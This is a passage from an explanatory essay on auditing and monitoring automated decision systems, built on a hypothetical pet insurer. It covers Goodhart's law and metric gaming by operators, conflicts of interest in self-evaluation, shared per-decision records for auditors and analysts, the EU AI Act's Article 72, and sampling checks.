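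But ignorance is a weak defence if the organisation ought to have known. The US guidance leaves regulators free to act against a bank that managed its models badly, and a bank that never compared its decisions with outcomes would struggle to show that it managed them well. A finding does the least damage when a dated response follows it. If the insurer's records showed that it found the problem on 3 March, sent the doubtful claims to handlers on 5 March and reopened the wrongful refusals by May, those records would help its defence as well as its customers. The law could strengthen this incentive by treating firms that find and correct their own errors more leniently than firms that wait for a complaint.

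Examiners can also distort monitoring by turning a useful measurement into a target. Workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Suppose an examiner expects at least 97% of the tidy insurer's automated decisions to be right, but only 96.3% are. The insurer could raise its threshold, or it could split 2,500 simple vet bills, which the system never gets wrong, into two decisions each. Splitting the bills would leave 294 errors in 10,500 decisions instead of 8,000, so reported accuracy would rise to 97.2% even though no customer would be better off.

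The same thing happened less deliberately with the US immigration tool, whose designers changed its scoring partly to lower the rate at which supervisors overrode it. An examiner can make such tricks harder by asking for the raw counts in each score band and segment, with a fixed definition of a decision, instead of a single percentage. Leaving some checks unannounced also helps, because the insurer can't prepare claims in advance if it doesn't know which 200 an outside reviewer will pick.

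Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easiest to find. An examiner who asks the hypothetical insurer only for results it already has will learn a lot about refusals, because customers appeal them, but almost nothing about wrongful payments.

Operators who evaluate their own systems have the most direct conflict of interest. The invented insurer's handlers decide whether the system was right, its analysts decide which claims to sample, and its head of claims decides how many errors are acceptable. If their bonuses all depend on the share of claims the system decides alone, each can bias the result slightly without lying. Compliance checks have the same weakness. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

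The Federal Reserve calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it corrected. Its guidance recognises that the teams that build and validate a model may have conflicting incentives, but says the quality of validation depends more on rigour than on where the validators sit in the organisation. That is reasonable for a small firm that can't afford a separate department. At the invented insurer, the head of claims could still set the tolerance, as long as somebody else drew the random sample and the second reviewers didn't know what the system had proposed.

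### Using one set of records for both

An organisation doesn't need one database for auditors and another for analysts. Most fields of a good per-decision record serve both, though for different reasons:

| Field | What an auditor can check | What an analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in force | Whether an authorised person approved it | Whether it fits the scores and the costs |
| Version | Whether staff tested it before release | Whether it does better than the old one on similar cases |
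| Reviewer's verdict | Whether a qualified person reviewed the case | Whether the system is too cautious or too weak |
| Time | Whether the organisation met its deadlines | Whether performance is drifting |
| Later outcome | Whether staff corrected proven errors | Whether confidence matches accuracy |

Keeping separate records for audits and monitoring would cost more, and the two versions could diverge. If the compliance database listed the invented insurer's threshold as 0.90 while the system was using 0.85, an auditor could approve a setting that was no longer in use. It is safer for the live system to write each record once and for everyone to work from that record. Auditors can then read the full file for the few dozen claims they review, and analysts can read the few fields they need from every claim.

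Some information should be stored outside the individual records and linked to them. The approval of a threshold applies to thousands of claims, so the insurer can store it once, with its date, author and reasons, and have each record refer to it. If the untidy insurer could still reach the engineer who chose the 0.95 threshold, it could fix its biggest weakness this way in an afternoon.

The AI Act allows the two uses to be combined. Financial institutions that already have monitoring plans under EU financial services law may add the Article 72 duties for their high-risk systems to those plans, as long as this gives an equivalent level of protection. A lender that already compares predicted defaults with actual ones wouldn't have to set up a second programme.

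Auditors can then examine the monitoring as well as the paperwork. For the invented insurer, they could start with a random sample of 60 records. If one record in 20 lacked a reviewer's verdict or a threshold, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one such record. They could also check the records against the insurer's accounts to find decisions that were never recorded.

Next, auditors could recalculate the analysts' results from the raw records. If an auditor gets 84% for the doubtful band but the analysts reported 92%, the auditor should ask which claims the analysts left out. If both get 84% and the threshold is still 0.90 six months later, the measurement was sound, and the auditor should ask who received the result and why they didn't act.
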